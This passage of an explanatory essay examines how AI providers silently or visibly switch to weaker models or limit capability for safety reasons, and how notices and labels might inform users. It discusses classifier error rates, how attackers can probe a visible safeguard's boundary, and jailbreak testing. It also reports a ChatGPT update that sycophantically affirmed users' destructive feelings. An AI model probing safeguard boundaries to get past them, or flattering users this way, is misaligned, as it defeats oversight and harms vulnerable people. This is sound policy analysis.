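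Brief and extensive reasoning had about the same effect, but the brief version was a shortened copy of the long one and supported the same recommendation, so participants had no reason to trust one more than the other. The result therefore doesn't show whether people can use the length of the reasoning to judge effort. It is not yet known whether people would overrate a weak model that shows a few lines of thinking, but the size of the effect from even a brief display makes it likely. Citations can mislead in a similar way. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that they can increase trust even when they support a claim only weakly.

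Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether such displays help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Five groups of 25 high school graduates saw eight problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an AI's answer. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. The problems were too hard for them to solve, so they had to judge by what they saw.

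| What people saw with the question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 61% | about 53% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | about 52% | 56% |
| The full reasoning | 76% | about 55% | 60% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | about 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | about 47% | 60% |

The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the precision and recall that Palod and colleagues report. They conclude that full reasoning persuades people without informing them. Their data support a slightly more favorable view, since most of the additional answers people accepted when they saw the reasoning were right, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong ones. Only the arguments for and against clearly lowered that share, and with groups this small, a six-point difference is weak evidence.

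The summary, which is what most products show, barely helped. People who saw only the answer caught about 47% of the wrong ones, whereas the worked example assumes that a check catches every error. If a check costs 1 unit and catches 47% of errors, it is worthwhile only when the error rate is above about 27%. The weak model's error rate is 20%, so a user who can't verify answers independently should leave even that model's answers unchecked, whether or not they are labeled. Knowing which model answered would help this user mainly in deciding whether to ask a stronger one.

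## Switching for safety reasons, and the case for hiding it

A user who learns that a weak model wrote an answer can usually ask a stronger one. This may not work after a safety switch, because the provider changed models to keep the stronger one from handling the request. The provider may also have a reason to hide the switch, since attackers would see a notice as well as honest users. Anthropic relied on that reason when it launched Claude Fable 5 with a hidden safeguard in June 2026, but it abandoned the policy within days.

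### From a flag to a different model

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage check for Codex, the company's programming tool. A fast classifier flags prompts and answers that concern cybersecurity, and a slower model assigns each one to one of OpenAI's risk categories. Low-risk requests are legitimate or educational but could conceivably help an attacker. High-risk requests include complex break-in techniques and large-scale scanning, and the worst category covers outright harm, such as stealing passwords. OpenAI may send high-risk traffic to a less capable model. It also tracks each account's risk over time, so a user's earlier requests can affect how it handles later ones.

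Anthropic trains its classifiers from a written set of rules, which it calls a constitution. The rules are hard to write because the same request can serve good and bad ends. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A refusal would give a researcher developing such a drug no help, whereas a weaker model can help with part of the work while offering a would-be poisoner less than the strong model could. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic called an answer from the older Claude Opus 4.8 "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

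Switching for safety reasons works best when the two models differ a lot in the dangerous skill and little in everything else. In OpenAI's simulated attacks on computer networks, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 80% of scenarios and GPT-5.2, its fallback, in 47%. An attacker switched to the fallback would therefore still get some help, though much less.

### September 2025: emotional messages in ChatGPT

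A provider may also want to switch a conversation to a more careful model. The Decoder reported that an update in the spring of 2025 made ChatGPT's GPT-4o so eager to please that it affirmed users' destructive feelings, even suicidal ones. OpenAI withdrew the update. In September it announced that it would route conversations showing acute distress to other models. Later that month, people who had selected GPT-4o found that other models were answering some of their messages without any notice in ChatGPT. Users identified one of these as a stricter model named "gpt-5-chat-safety".

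Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the test in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on September 28. He said ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model or GPT-5 when a conversation turned sensitive or emotional. The system chose whether to switch for each message, and the switch was temporary. ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

Asking ChatGPT whether it had switched models was a poor substitute for a notice, because users had to suspect a switch before they could ask about it. The router also chose a model separately for each message, so the question might reach a different model from the one that had written the puzzling answer. The Decoder described one user's tests, which suggested that prompts about the model's persona or awareness also triggered the switch. Asking ChatGPT about itself might therefore have caused a switch.

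In the same tests, harmless personal or emotional messages often went to the stricter model. The tests can't show how common this was across ChatGPT, but they suggest the router responded to much more than the acute distress OpenAI had first described. Critics complained that OpenAI was blurring the line between protecting children and restricting everyone.

Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that paying subscribers were especially angry. They had chosen a model, could not turn the routing off, and had no clear way to see when it happened. One called the model menu "basically UI theater". Many of them preferred GPT-4o for its warmth and had found GPT-5 cold. For them, a change of manner in the middle of a personal conversation was a loss even if the new answer was safer or more accurate.

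Their complaint doesn't settle whether OpenAI should have switched models. Someone in distress may be unable to judge well which model is good for them, and a notice could feel like a rebuke. But neither is a reason to make a user who was discussing a novel or a bad day at work guess whether the model had changed.

### February 2026: Codex requests sent to GPT-5.2

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) disclosed that OpenAI might automatically send requests with elevated cyber risk to GPT-5.2. Developers who thought OpenAI had misjudged them could report it with a feedback command or apply to Trusted Access for Cyber, which checks users' identities before giving them fuller access. People who read the announcement closely could know that such switches existed, but Codex did not yet tell users when one happened.

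The subscriber whose log showed GPT-5.2 noticed the change on February 12, according to the Hacker News thread *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). The switching later resumed even though the subscriber had verified their identity. They wrote that by then the difference was obvious enough to notice quickly.

This case shows that users can sometimes sense a switch, but the slowness that first made the subscriber suspicious was an unreliable clue. In an OpenAI forum thread, also called *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, one user found the genuine new model about three times slower than its predecessor on the first day and wondered whether the servers were busy.

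Another participant in that thread complained of "false triggers about cybersecurity" and quoted an OpenAI statement about plans to notify users of the rerouting in every version of Codex, with a link to the verification page. A bug reportedly caused some of the mistaken flags, and OpenAI seems to have fixed it soon afterwards.

What a wrongly flagged programmer lost depended on the work. OpenAI's launch results, all at the highest effort setting, give a rough idea:

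| Test | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering tasks (SWE-Bench Pro) | 56.8% | 55.6% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 77.3% | 62.2% |
| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld-Verified) | 64.7% | 37.9% |
| Hacking challenges | 77.6% | 67.7% |

The switch would have been nearly harmless on the first kind of task. But a programmer who had left Codex to run a long series of commands could expect noticeably more failures and, if not told about the switch, would probably have blamed the instructions, the code or the new model.

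OpenAI has since changed its approach. It says that with GPT-5.6, Codex warns users when a request needs additional safety checks and may take longer. Users can wait or retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. OpenAI promises not to silently switch models "through this control". That wording leaves open silent switching through other controls, such as the limits based on account activity that came up in the August dispute over GPT-5.6 Pro. The additional checks can also apply to every request from an account for a while, including requests unrelated to security or biology.

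According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, developers who use OpenAI's models in their own software may get an error instead of a weaker answer, or may temporarily lose access. An error is disruptive, but the developer's program can detect it and respond.

### June 2026: weaker answers from the same model

Claude Fable 5 went on general release on June 9, 2026. Its safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one) switched the conversation to Opus 4.8 and notified the user. Anthropic treated a fourth area differently, under a policy described in the model's 319-page system card. Willison (2026) quoted the policy the day after the release in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*.

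The fourth area was frontier language model development, such as work on training systems or the design of specialised chips. Anthropic said it would limit Claude's effectiveness on requests in this area because recent models could speed up their own development. The safeguards "will not be visible to the user", and Fable 5 would not fall back to another model.

Anthropic listed three methods that can make Fable 5 less useful without replacing it with another model. *Prompt modification* changes the text that the model receives. *Steering vectors* are patterns of numbers added to the model's internal activity to change its behaviour in a particular way. *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* retrains a small part of the model, or a small addition to it.

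This was therefore a hidden loss of capability within one model, not a hidden switch between models. An accurate model name on each answer would have exposed the substitution in the ChatGPT and Codex cases. That remedy would have misled users here, because they would have taken the name as a sign of full-strength help. Anthropic's phrase "limit effectiveness" could also mean either vaguer advice, which an expert might recognise, or plausible advice that didn't work.

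The backlash began within hours of the launch, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). It included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic and at least one former employee. Anthropic soon apologised. By June 11 it had announced that, starting that week, flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice every time, and that developers would receive a reason for each refusal.

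### Anthropic's case for concealment

In the announcement that withdrew the policy, which Willison quoted, Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that building a robust one takes time. It said an invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives (harmless requests that the check treats as dangerous).

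The argument for hiding switches is that notices help attackers find the boundary between requests that trigger a switch and those that don't. By comparing which requests bring a notice and which get an ordinary answer, an attacker can eventually get a fair idea of where the boundary lies. The provider then has to add a margin for error by moving the boundary to cover some harmless requests. Anthropic's biology classifier has such a margin, in which it blocks requests that are very likely benign. If nobody can see the boundary, the provider can draw it closer to the dangerous requests and affect fewer harmless ones.

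Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Its visible safeguards triggered in just under 5% of sessions. The difference is weak evidence about the downsides of visibility, because one figure counts traffic and the other counts sessions, which may contain many requests. Far more people also ask about health or computer security than about training frontier models.

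Concealment would probably have slowed probing without stopping it. Anthropic had published the policy, so a competing laboratory knew what to look for. It could also measure the quality of technical help, for example by timing Fable 5's code against code from another model. Students and small research groups have less time and equipment for such tests. The well-funded developers that Anthropic most wanted to slow down may therefore have been the best able to detect the weakened answers.

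Visible safeguards also have other defences. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that spread over many requests. Before launch, it paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a safeguard across many different requests. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. These results concern the cybersecurity classifiers, which Anthropic had spent months improving. They suggest that a visible check can be fairly robust, but they don't suggest that Anthropic could have built one for AI development in time for the launch.

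### Doubt about every related answer

Critics argued that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't. Language models often give weak answers even without any safeguard, so once users know that some weak answers are deliberate, they have to wonder whether each weak answer they get is one of those.

That doubt is more reasonable for some users than for others. Suppose Fable 5 gives weak answers to 10% of hard engineering questions without the safeguard, and the safeguard always makes an answer weak. At the average intervention rate of 0.03%, the safeguard would account for about one weak answer in 330. But the requests it targeted were not spread evenly. If the affected organisations sent 1% of all traffic and received all of the interventions, the safeguard would reach 3% of their requests, and about one in four of their weak answers would be deliberate.

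A university researcher who writes software for training models could belong to either group and cannot tell which. A visible safeguard largely removes this problem, because an answer without a notice is the model's ordinary output.

A safeguard's mistakes also do more harm when they are hidden. An engineer who sees a notice can take the question to another model within minutes, but without one may spend a week on a poor design or drop a good idea because its test failed. If a hidden safeguard wrongly weakens 1 request in 10,000 and a visible one wrongly redirects 10, the hidden one does less harm to honest users only if each of its mistakes harms them less than ten times as much. Anthropic never published an estimate of how much broader the visible version would have to be, so nobody outside the company can make this comparison with real figures. The comparison also leaves out the time people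 lose doubting answers that no safeguard has touched.

Some of the strongest objections had little to do with secrecy, and notifying users of the switch would not resolve them. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's, which would widen an imbalance of power without stopping the frontier from advancing. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, feared that medical researchers would lose help with the AI part of their work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, thought the policy strengthened the accusation that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly.

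Anthropic conceded that users should be able to see which safeguards apply to them and why. It kept the restriction, maintained that visible safeguards are harder to build, and warned that users might meet more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the visibility but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. The critics Goldman quotes did not dispute that attackers can probe a visible check, so that part of Anthropic's case went largely unanswered. In the ChatGPT dispute, Nield accepted that OpenAI has a duty to look after vulnerable users, especially young ones, but reported that many adults felt patronised.

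### Anthropic's visible fallback

Anthropic now uses a visible fallback for frontier AI development as well. Suppose someone asks Fable 5 why a company's website keeps crashing. Claude searches the web and reads a page containing attack code, which causes a classifier to flag the conversation even though the user typed nothing suspicious. Claude then reruns the request on Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice that the model has changed, and the new answer has a label naming Opus.

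According to Anthropic, the model selector then stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation. If the user next asks for help with an apology to customers, Opus answers that too. The user can select Fable 5 again at any time, but the classifier may flag the conversation again while the flagged material is still in it.

ChatGPT's safety router, by contrast, went back to the default model after each sensitive message. Staying on the weaker model means harmless follow-up questions get weaker answers, but it is easier to understand because the selector shows which model is active and the user decides when to go back. Someone who misses the notice can still find the change in the selector or on the label.

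Users can also turn off the setting "Switch models when a message is flagged". A flag then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message and retry it on the original model or send it unchanged to a less capable one. The pause prevents the mode error of relying on a weaker model by accident. It suits someone at the screen better than someone who leaves Claude Code running overnight, because work stops until the user returns. Switching is on by default, and most people will leave it on if they treat this setting as they treated Claude Code's effort level.

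The model that takes over depends on the topic and on the model the user started with. Anthropic describes the rules for the Opus models on a separate help page.

| Flagged topic | Starting on Fable 5 or 5.1 | Starting on Opus 5 | Starting on Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | No switch | Opus 5 |
| Frontier AI development | An Opus model | No switch | Opus 5 |
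| Distillation | An Opus model | Blocked | Blocked |

Few users could work these rules out from experience. A biology question might trigger a switch on Opus 5.5 but not on Opus 5, because Anthropic judges the older model less able to help with dangerous research. With the notice, users don't have to learn the table. But the notice doesn't give a biologist access to the stronger model, so Anthropic also runs verification programmes that can reduce restrictions for some security and life-science organisations.

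### How often the checks are wrong

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published the share of harmless requests that their checks flag, the simplest measure of error. OpenAI comes closest, reporting its Codex monitor's *precision* (the share of flagged items that deserved a flag) and *recall* (the share of items deserving a flag that the monitor caught).

The monitor had 37.1% precision and 77.8% recall on user prompts, and 24.1% precision and 88.8% recall on the model's answers. About 63 of every 100 flagged prompts and 76 of every 100 flagged answers were therefore false alarms. OpenAI built the test from borderline cases and from attacks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor, so the figures don't describe ordinary traffic. OpenAI says it accepts lower precision to catch as many dangerous interactions as possible.

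Ordinary requests are easier to classify, but so few of them are dangerous that most flags could still be mistakes. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, and a check catches 78% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, it would flag 78 dangerous ones and 999 harmless ones, so about 93% of its flags would be wrong. The provider could then be right that the check rarely bothers anyone, even if flagged users are also right that its flags are usually mistaken.

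Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions counts every fallback, justified or not, but its August 2026 biology update gives a better idea of how many biology fallbacks were unnecessary. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85% while still generally catching harmful and dual-use requests. So roughly 85 of every 100 earlier biology fallbacks involved requests that Anthropic now considers suitable for Fable 5, such as questions about symptoms or laboratory results. Those users got a weaker model for about two months, but they saw a notice of the switch.

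By September, Anthropic counted frontier AI development among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, together with biology and distillation. This counts against the argument that a visible safeguard must catch many more harmless requests. The ranking is limited evidence, though, because Anthropic gave no numbers and the main category left for comparison is cybersecurity, where it tells users to expect frequent fallbacks. Still, three months after the safeguard became visible, Anthropic was confident enough in it to charge customers for requests that it blocks before any answer appears. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks and can do so without hiding anything, but customers whom the classifier flags by mistake also have to pay it.

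## Notices and labels that show a switch

Claude's safety fallback uses both a notice and a label. A notice may come early enough for the user to do something different, whereas a label can only affect what the user does with an existing answer.

### Timing, content and duration

Suppose the subscriber from the earlier example is about to paste in the whole lease when the 160-message allowance runs out. ChatGPT could announce the drop to the mini model in at least three ways, shown here with invented wording.

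| When | What appears on the screen | What the subscriber can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | "You have reached your limit. Until 3:40 the mini model will answer. It misses more conflicts in long documents. Continue or wait?" | Wait until 3:40, send only the two clauses that matter, or continue and plan to check the reply |
| With the answer | "GPT-5.5 mini" under the reply | Check the reply or ask again later, if the name means anything to them |
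| On request | Nothing, until the subscriber asks which model answered | The same, but only after becoming suspicious |

A notice before the switch leaves users the most choices, but it requires a click even when the next question is trivial. Software can give this notice when a quota is running out, but not always when a server fails halfway through an answer. Requiring users to approve every routing choice would also bring back the model menu that the router replaced.

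A user who knows why a switch happened has a better idea of what to try next. If a quota has run out, waiting helps. If the servers are busy, trying again in ten minutes may be enough. If a safety flag caused the switch, the user can reword the request or apply for verification. A label that reads only "The mini model is answering" doesn't show which of these happened.

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), a review of experiments on showing people what an automated system is doing, provides some evidence for giving reasons. Licensed nuclear plant operators reported no better grasp of the situation when the system only showed which equipment had failed, but they did when spoken feedback also explained why. The operators rated their own understanding, so part of the gain may have been confidence.

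The evidence for spelling out consequences is weaker. In another experiment from the review, a robot announced what it saw and which way it was turning. Its supervisors' awareness did not improve when it also said that the turn would avoid a collision. The supervisors could probably have guessed this, but few people could guess what a mini model does badly when it works on a lease.

The notice should also last as long as the switch. If only one reply came from another model, a label on that reply is enough. If the mini model will answer until 3:40, a notice near the text box should show this until then, so that the subscriber doesn't have to remember a pop-up that faded after five seconds. A lasting notice also lets people finish a thought before they turn to it. Sarter's *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* describes an experiment in which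 people were slower to begin an interrupting task when it appeared on a screen than when they heard it. The lasting display allowed them to put the task off. Such a delay is convenient for a quota notice but risky for an urgent one.

### Pilots who saw the mode and left it alone

An airliner's mode display works like a permanent label, using a few abbreviations on the main flight display to show which mode the automation is in. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots to find out how well they monitored the mode display.

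Mumaw's slides *What's it doing now?* (2000) appear to describe the same study. Ten captains and ten first officers from two American airlines flew a simulated hour-long trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The researchers planted several events, including false changes on the mode display, and afterwards tested the pilots' understanding of the automation.

Mumaw and Billman's *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* describes one of these events, in which the researchers put the aircraft into VNAV ALT mode during cruise. In this mode, the aircraft does not start down at the programmed descent point. The display showed the mode correctly, but only four of the 20 pilots made sure the aircraft was in the right mode before that point. Of the other 16, nine looked at the wrong mode and did nothing about it, and seven apparently never looked. Even if all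 four successful pilots looked at the display, about 70% of those who looked left the mode unchanged. Many of the pilots were surprised when the aircraft failed to descend.

Mumaw and Billman leave open whether the nine pilots failed to take in the letters or took them in without knowing what they implied. Either failure could also occur with a label that reads "GPT-5.5 mini", since chatbot users have no training comparable to that of these pilots, who flew only the 747-400. A display reading "will not descend" would presumably have helped more of the nine than "VNAV ALT" did.

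People also miss signals that are quite plain. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled results from 25 simulator studies of unexpected events. Pilots missed 39% of the events that appeared inside the cockpit, such as a warning light, and 29% of those they could have seen through the window. For cockpit events, the miss rate was 41% for both the first surprise of the experiment and later ones, so meeting one surprise did not make pilots better at catching the next.

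These rates are more relevant to a programmer running a coding tool in another window than to someone reading a chatbot's reply, who is already looking at the right part of the screen.

For that programmer, touch or sound may work better than more text. Sarter reports tests in which instructor pilots flew a desktop simulator and had to detect mode changes they hadn't commanded. With a small vibrating device on the wrist, they detected nearly all of the changes even when they were busiest, and did no worse at their other tasks. Coloured signals at the edge of vision also helped, but pilots still missed a considerable number. The device vibrated at one of two places on the wrist to show which of two kinds of change had occurred, and pilots confused them only seven times in 168. Vibration can therefore convey simple information as well as an alert, so a phone could use one pattern for "still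 working on a smaller model" and another for "stopped".

A third option is to mark what the change affects. *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance* (2019) tested a display that puts a green border around the speed, altitude or heading when a mode change affects it. In a test with 20 participants, the display improved situational awareness compared with the usual design. A chat product could similarly mark the paragraphs of a long document that the weaker model wrote, so readers know where to look.

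### Whether seeing more helps people decide

Researchers call a system *transparent* if people can see what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Van de Merwe and colleagues found 17 experiments, published up to January 2021, on displays that show this information. In some, people judged a system's proposals, such as which drone to send on a mission. In others, people supervised the system and stepped in when necessary, or only watched it.

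The overall trend was favourable. When people judging proposals had more information, they often accepted more of the good ones and rejected more of the bad ones. Nine of the 17 experiments measured situation awareness, meaning how well people grasp what is happening and what will come next, with mixed results. Mental workload rose in only two experiments, which slightly eases the concern that extra information will overwhelm people. But 12 of the experiments used people who weren't experts in the task, and the smallest experiment had only ten participants.

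Where a notice appears seems to matter. Nuclear plant operators responded faster to faults when information about the automation appeared next to the components it was controlling. When a different system ran the whole plant and showed its activities on separate screens, the operators got no clear benefit and noticed fewer deviations in the process. This counts against putting a model's name on a settings page or in a log that the user must open.

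Two later meta-analyses reached different conclusions. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises one by Sargent and colleagues, which found a large gain in accuracy, a medium gain in speed and greater dependence on the automation. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. "Transparency" covers anything from a confidence score to a diagram of the system's reasoning, so the average probably depends heavily on which displays the studies tested.

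The greater dependence would be welcome if people relied more only on good advice. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with 193 people, mostly students, in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023). On each of 120 trials, an automated aid recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission. The aid was correct on either 65% or 90% of trials, depending on the group. All participants saw the aid's scores for each vehicle, and half also saw how it had calculated them, including which hazards it had taken into account.

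The fuller display cut the average time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds and made the task feel slightly easier. It also solved one of the two problems Gegoff and colleagues set out to solve. With the plainer display, people made worse use of correct advice from the less reliable aid than from the more reliable one, and with the fuller display this difference disappeared. But the fuller display didn't help people catch the reliable aid's rare mistakes. They rejected 65% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 67% with the plainer display. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people stop examining the details once they believe a system is reliable.

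A label might have the same uneven effect, helping people use a weak model well but doing little about errors from a strong one. This is a guess, because none of these experiments tested a notice that a different model had taken over.

Three studies from 2025 narrow down when extra information helps. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* found that it improved performance only when a recommendation came with it, which favours notices that suggest what to do. In *The benefits of automation transparency*, extra information helped only people with better control of their attention to use the automation more accurately. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let people choose how much to see, but this made them no more accurate than a fixed display did. That result bears on notices with details that appear only when a user opens them.

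### Showing change inside a single model

A model's behaviour can also drift during a conversation without any switch. For *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) built a chat window that displays this drift. Their study is the closest test so far of a continuously updated label on a chatbot, although it concerns changes within one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rather than a switch between models.

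The display covers six traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romantic tone, sophistication and how robotic the model is. To find the internal pattern for a trait such as empathy, Karny and colleagues had the model answer questions under instructions to be empathetic and then under instructions to be the opposite. They averaged the model's internal activity in each case and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a list of numbers, v. When a user sends a message, the software reads the model's activity, a, just before the reply begins and calculates a score:

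s = (a · v) ÷ ‖v‖²

The score measures how far the current activity extends in the direction of v, in multiples of v's length. After rescaling, it runs from −1 (unempathetic) to 1 (empathetic). The score is ready before the first word of the reply, so the display can change before the user has read anything.

The 246 participants, all in the United States, each had two ten-minute conversations with a chatbot, the first without any display. In the second, 81 people again had no display, 85 had a chart that Karny and colleagues had calculated once from the chatbot's instructions, and 80 had a chart that changed after every message. The changing chart also came with a graph of past scores and a flashing cue for the trait whose score had changed most. Participants rated the chatbot on all six traits before and after chatting, and Karny and colleagues measured how far the ratings were from the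 scores.

Without a chart, people were typically off by 0.6 to 0.7 on the scale from −1 to 1, and chatting made their ratings slightly worse. Having either chart reduced the error by 0.36 standard deviations, which is a modest effect. If errors follow a bell curve, a random person with a chart would be more accurate than a random person without one about 60% of the time. The changing chart reduced error by 0.32 standard deviations more than the fixed one when ratings were compared with the average score over the conversation, but not when they were compared with the first or last score. Only people without a chart became more confident that they could predict the chatbot.

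A label that never updates can become wrong during a chat. For one participant, the fixed chart put the chatbot's empathy slightly above zero, but when the participant asked about retirement savings partway through, the empathy score dropped to −0.65 and stayed low. The participant noticed the coldness and disregarded the chart. Another participant used the fixed chart to guide their ratings and rated the model as mildly sycophantic, although its scores had been strongly towards honesty on most turns. A model name at the top of a chat would mislead people in the same way if the model switched partway through.

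The main weakness is that Karny and colleagues judged people's accuracy against the same scores that the charts displayed, so people who could see the scores were better at estimating them. Karny and colleagues reply that participants had to judge the whole conversation, which nobody could read from a chart of one moment. But the changing version included a graph of earlier turns, and a person could roughly average those scores by eye.

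People who disagreed with the scores were also not necessarily wrong. One participant ignored the changing chart, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the top rating, although its empathy score had been negative on every turn. If the replies did read as kind, this participant may have judged them accurately. Similarly, a label disclosing an otherwise hidden switch could warn of a weaker model when the answer is perfectly good.

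Karny and colleagues did not register their predictions in advance, and they accept that ten minutes is short and that the trait patterns apply only to this small model. A product that switches between models would need separate patterns for each, and its developers would have to show that a score of 0.3 means the same thing for every model.

### What notices cost

Nobody appears to have measured how many switch notices people will read before they start dismissing them. The nearest evidence is about interruptions in general. Sarter describes McFarlane's comparison of ways to interrupt someone. Interrupting people immediately got a prompt response, but they made more mistakes in the work they had been doing. Letting them choose when to respond protected continuous work but risked a late response. Codex used to offer a smaller model when users had used 90% of their quota. That was closer to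 letting people choose when to respond, which was possible because they still had some quota left.

A label can also do harm by making people doubt a correct answer. If "fast model" appears under a good translation, the reader may take it to mean "worse model" and do the work again. An experiment by Gegoff and colleagues gives this worry some support. They told one group that its aid was "only reasonably reliable" and the other that its aid was highly reliable. Average trust was 2.30 out of 5 in the first group and 3.14 in the second. But the first group's aid really was worse, and everyone saw after each trial whether the aid had been right, so the description may explain little of the difference. The more informative result is that people with the fuller display used the weaker aid's correct advice well despite trusting it less. "Less reliable on long documents" may therefore be a safer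 label than "fast model", since it gives the reader of a short translation no reason to doubt it.

The usual alternative, a bare model name, has the opposite problem, because many people will conclude nothing from it. Even an expert can't learn everything relevant from the name, since it doesn't include the effort level or whether the model searched the web. Schmalbach expects most casual users never to look at such details and wants designers to make them easy to ignore. A product could follow that advice by putting the technical name in small print and showing a prominent notice only for changes that require a decision.

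### When a notice is worth the interruption

A notice pays off only if the new model is noticeably less reliable at the task, a mistake would matter, and the user can do something about it. These conditions fit into one inequality:

a × (Δ × H − c) > k

Here Δ is the increase in the chance of a wrong answer, and H is the harm a wrong answer does. The user can remove that extra risk by acting on the notice, for example by waiting for the stronger model, which takes time c. The chance that the user reads the notice, understands it and acts on it is a, and the interruption takes time k. The figures below are invented, with H, c and k in minutes of the user's time.

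| Situation | Δ | H | c | a | Expected gain | k | Interrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 0.02 | 15 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.35 | 0.2 | No |
| Contract summary | 0.15 | 600 | 20 | 0.5 | 35 | 1 | Yes |
| Coding task, one step on a weaker model | 0.01 | 60 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.32 | 5 | No |
| Coding task, weaker model for the rest of the run | 0.30 | 120 | 6 | 0.8 | 24 | 5 | Yes |
| The same, with the programmer asleep | 0.30 | 120 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No use |

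For the recipe, even a notice that took no time to read would do slight harm, because anyone who acted on it would spend a minute to avoid an expected loss of 18 seconds. A small label is fine as long as people don't feel they ought to respond to it.

For the contract summary, a notice is well worth the interruption if it arrives before the user relies on the summary. It would not be worthwhile if the two models differed by less than about 3.7 percentage points on this kind of document. Only the provider is likely to know that difference, which it would have to measure separately for contracts, recipes and code. The notice would also be nearly useless to someone who must sign within five minutes and has nobody else to ask, because *a* would then be close to zero.

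Unnecessary notices about recipes also make users more likely to dismiss useful notices, an effect the recipe row doesn't include. Suppose a product announces every switch, and its users get so used to clicking the message away that *a* falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Each notice about a contract then saves 7 minutes on average instead of 35, so notice fatigue does the most harm to the users who had the best reason to read the notice.

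In the coding task, whether a notice should interrupt the programmer depends on what counts as one switch. A router may change models dozens of times in an afternoon, and none of those changes justifies breaking the programmer's concentration for five minutes. A fallback that will last for the rest of the run does justify an interruption, and a sound or vibration would reach a programmer who is working in another window. Brief changes can go into a summary at the end.

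If the fallback happens overnight, changing the notice's wording or timing won't help, because the programmer will read it only after the weaker model has finished the job. To avoid that, the programmer would have to decide in advance whether Codex or Claude Code may continue with a weaker model or must stop and wait.

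## Letting users choose, refuse or undo a switch

A programmer could decide in advance whether a coding tool may continue with a weaker model. They could also pick every model by hand, approve each switch, or reverse switches afterwards. These options all take attention, and people sometimes choose badly, so more control doesn't always produce better results.

### Experiments on who should make the change

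Researchers who study pilots, drivers and factory workers have compared adaptive automation, which changes its own level of help, with adaptable automation, where the person changes it. Gloria Calhoun's 2022 review found ten times as many publications on adaptive as on adaptable automation, according to *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (2025). The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reports her conclusion that the few direct comparisons generally favour adaptable automation on workload, performance and preference. The report also warns that people may be too busy to change the level themselves.

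In a 2012 paper on people supervising several autonomous vehicles, Kidwell, Calhoun and colleagues argued that letting operators set the level of automation can make them more attentive and confident but can also add to their workload. They therefore thought a system that rebalanced the work automatically might do better overall.

A recent experiment found that giving users a choice improved their understanding without clearly raising their workload. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested 24 US Army aviators on a desktop simulation. The aviators had to track a target, manage fuel, answer radio calls and put out warning lights at the same time. Software estimated their workload from the current mix of tasks. When the estimate rose too high, one version suggested a task to automate and let the aviator decide. Another version took over the task,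 and the aviator could not refuse or take it back.

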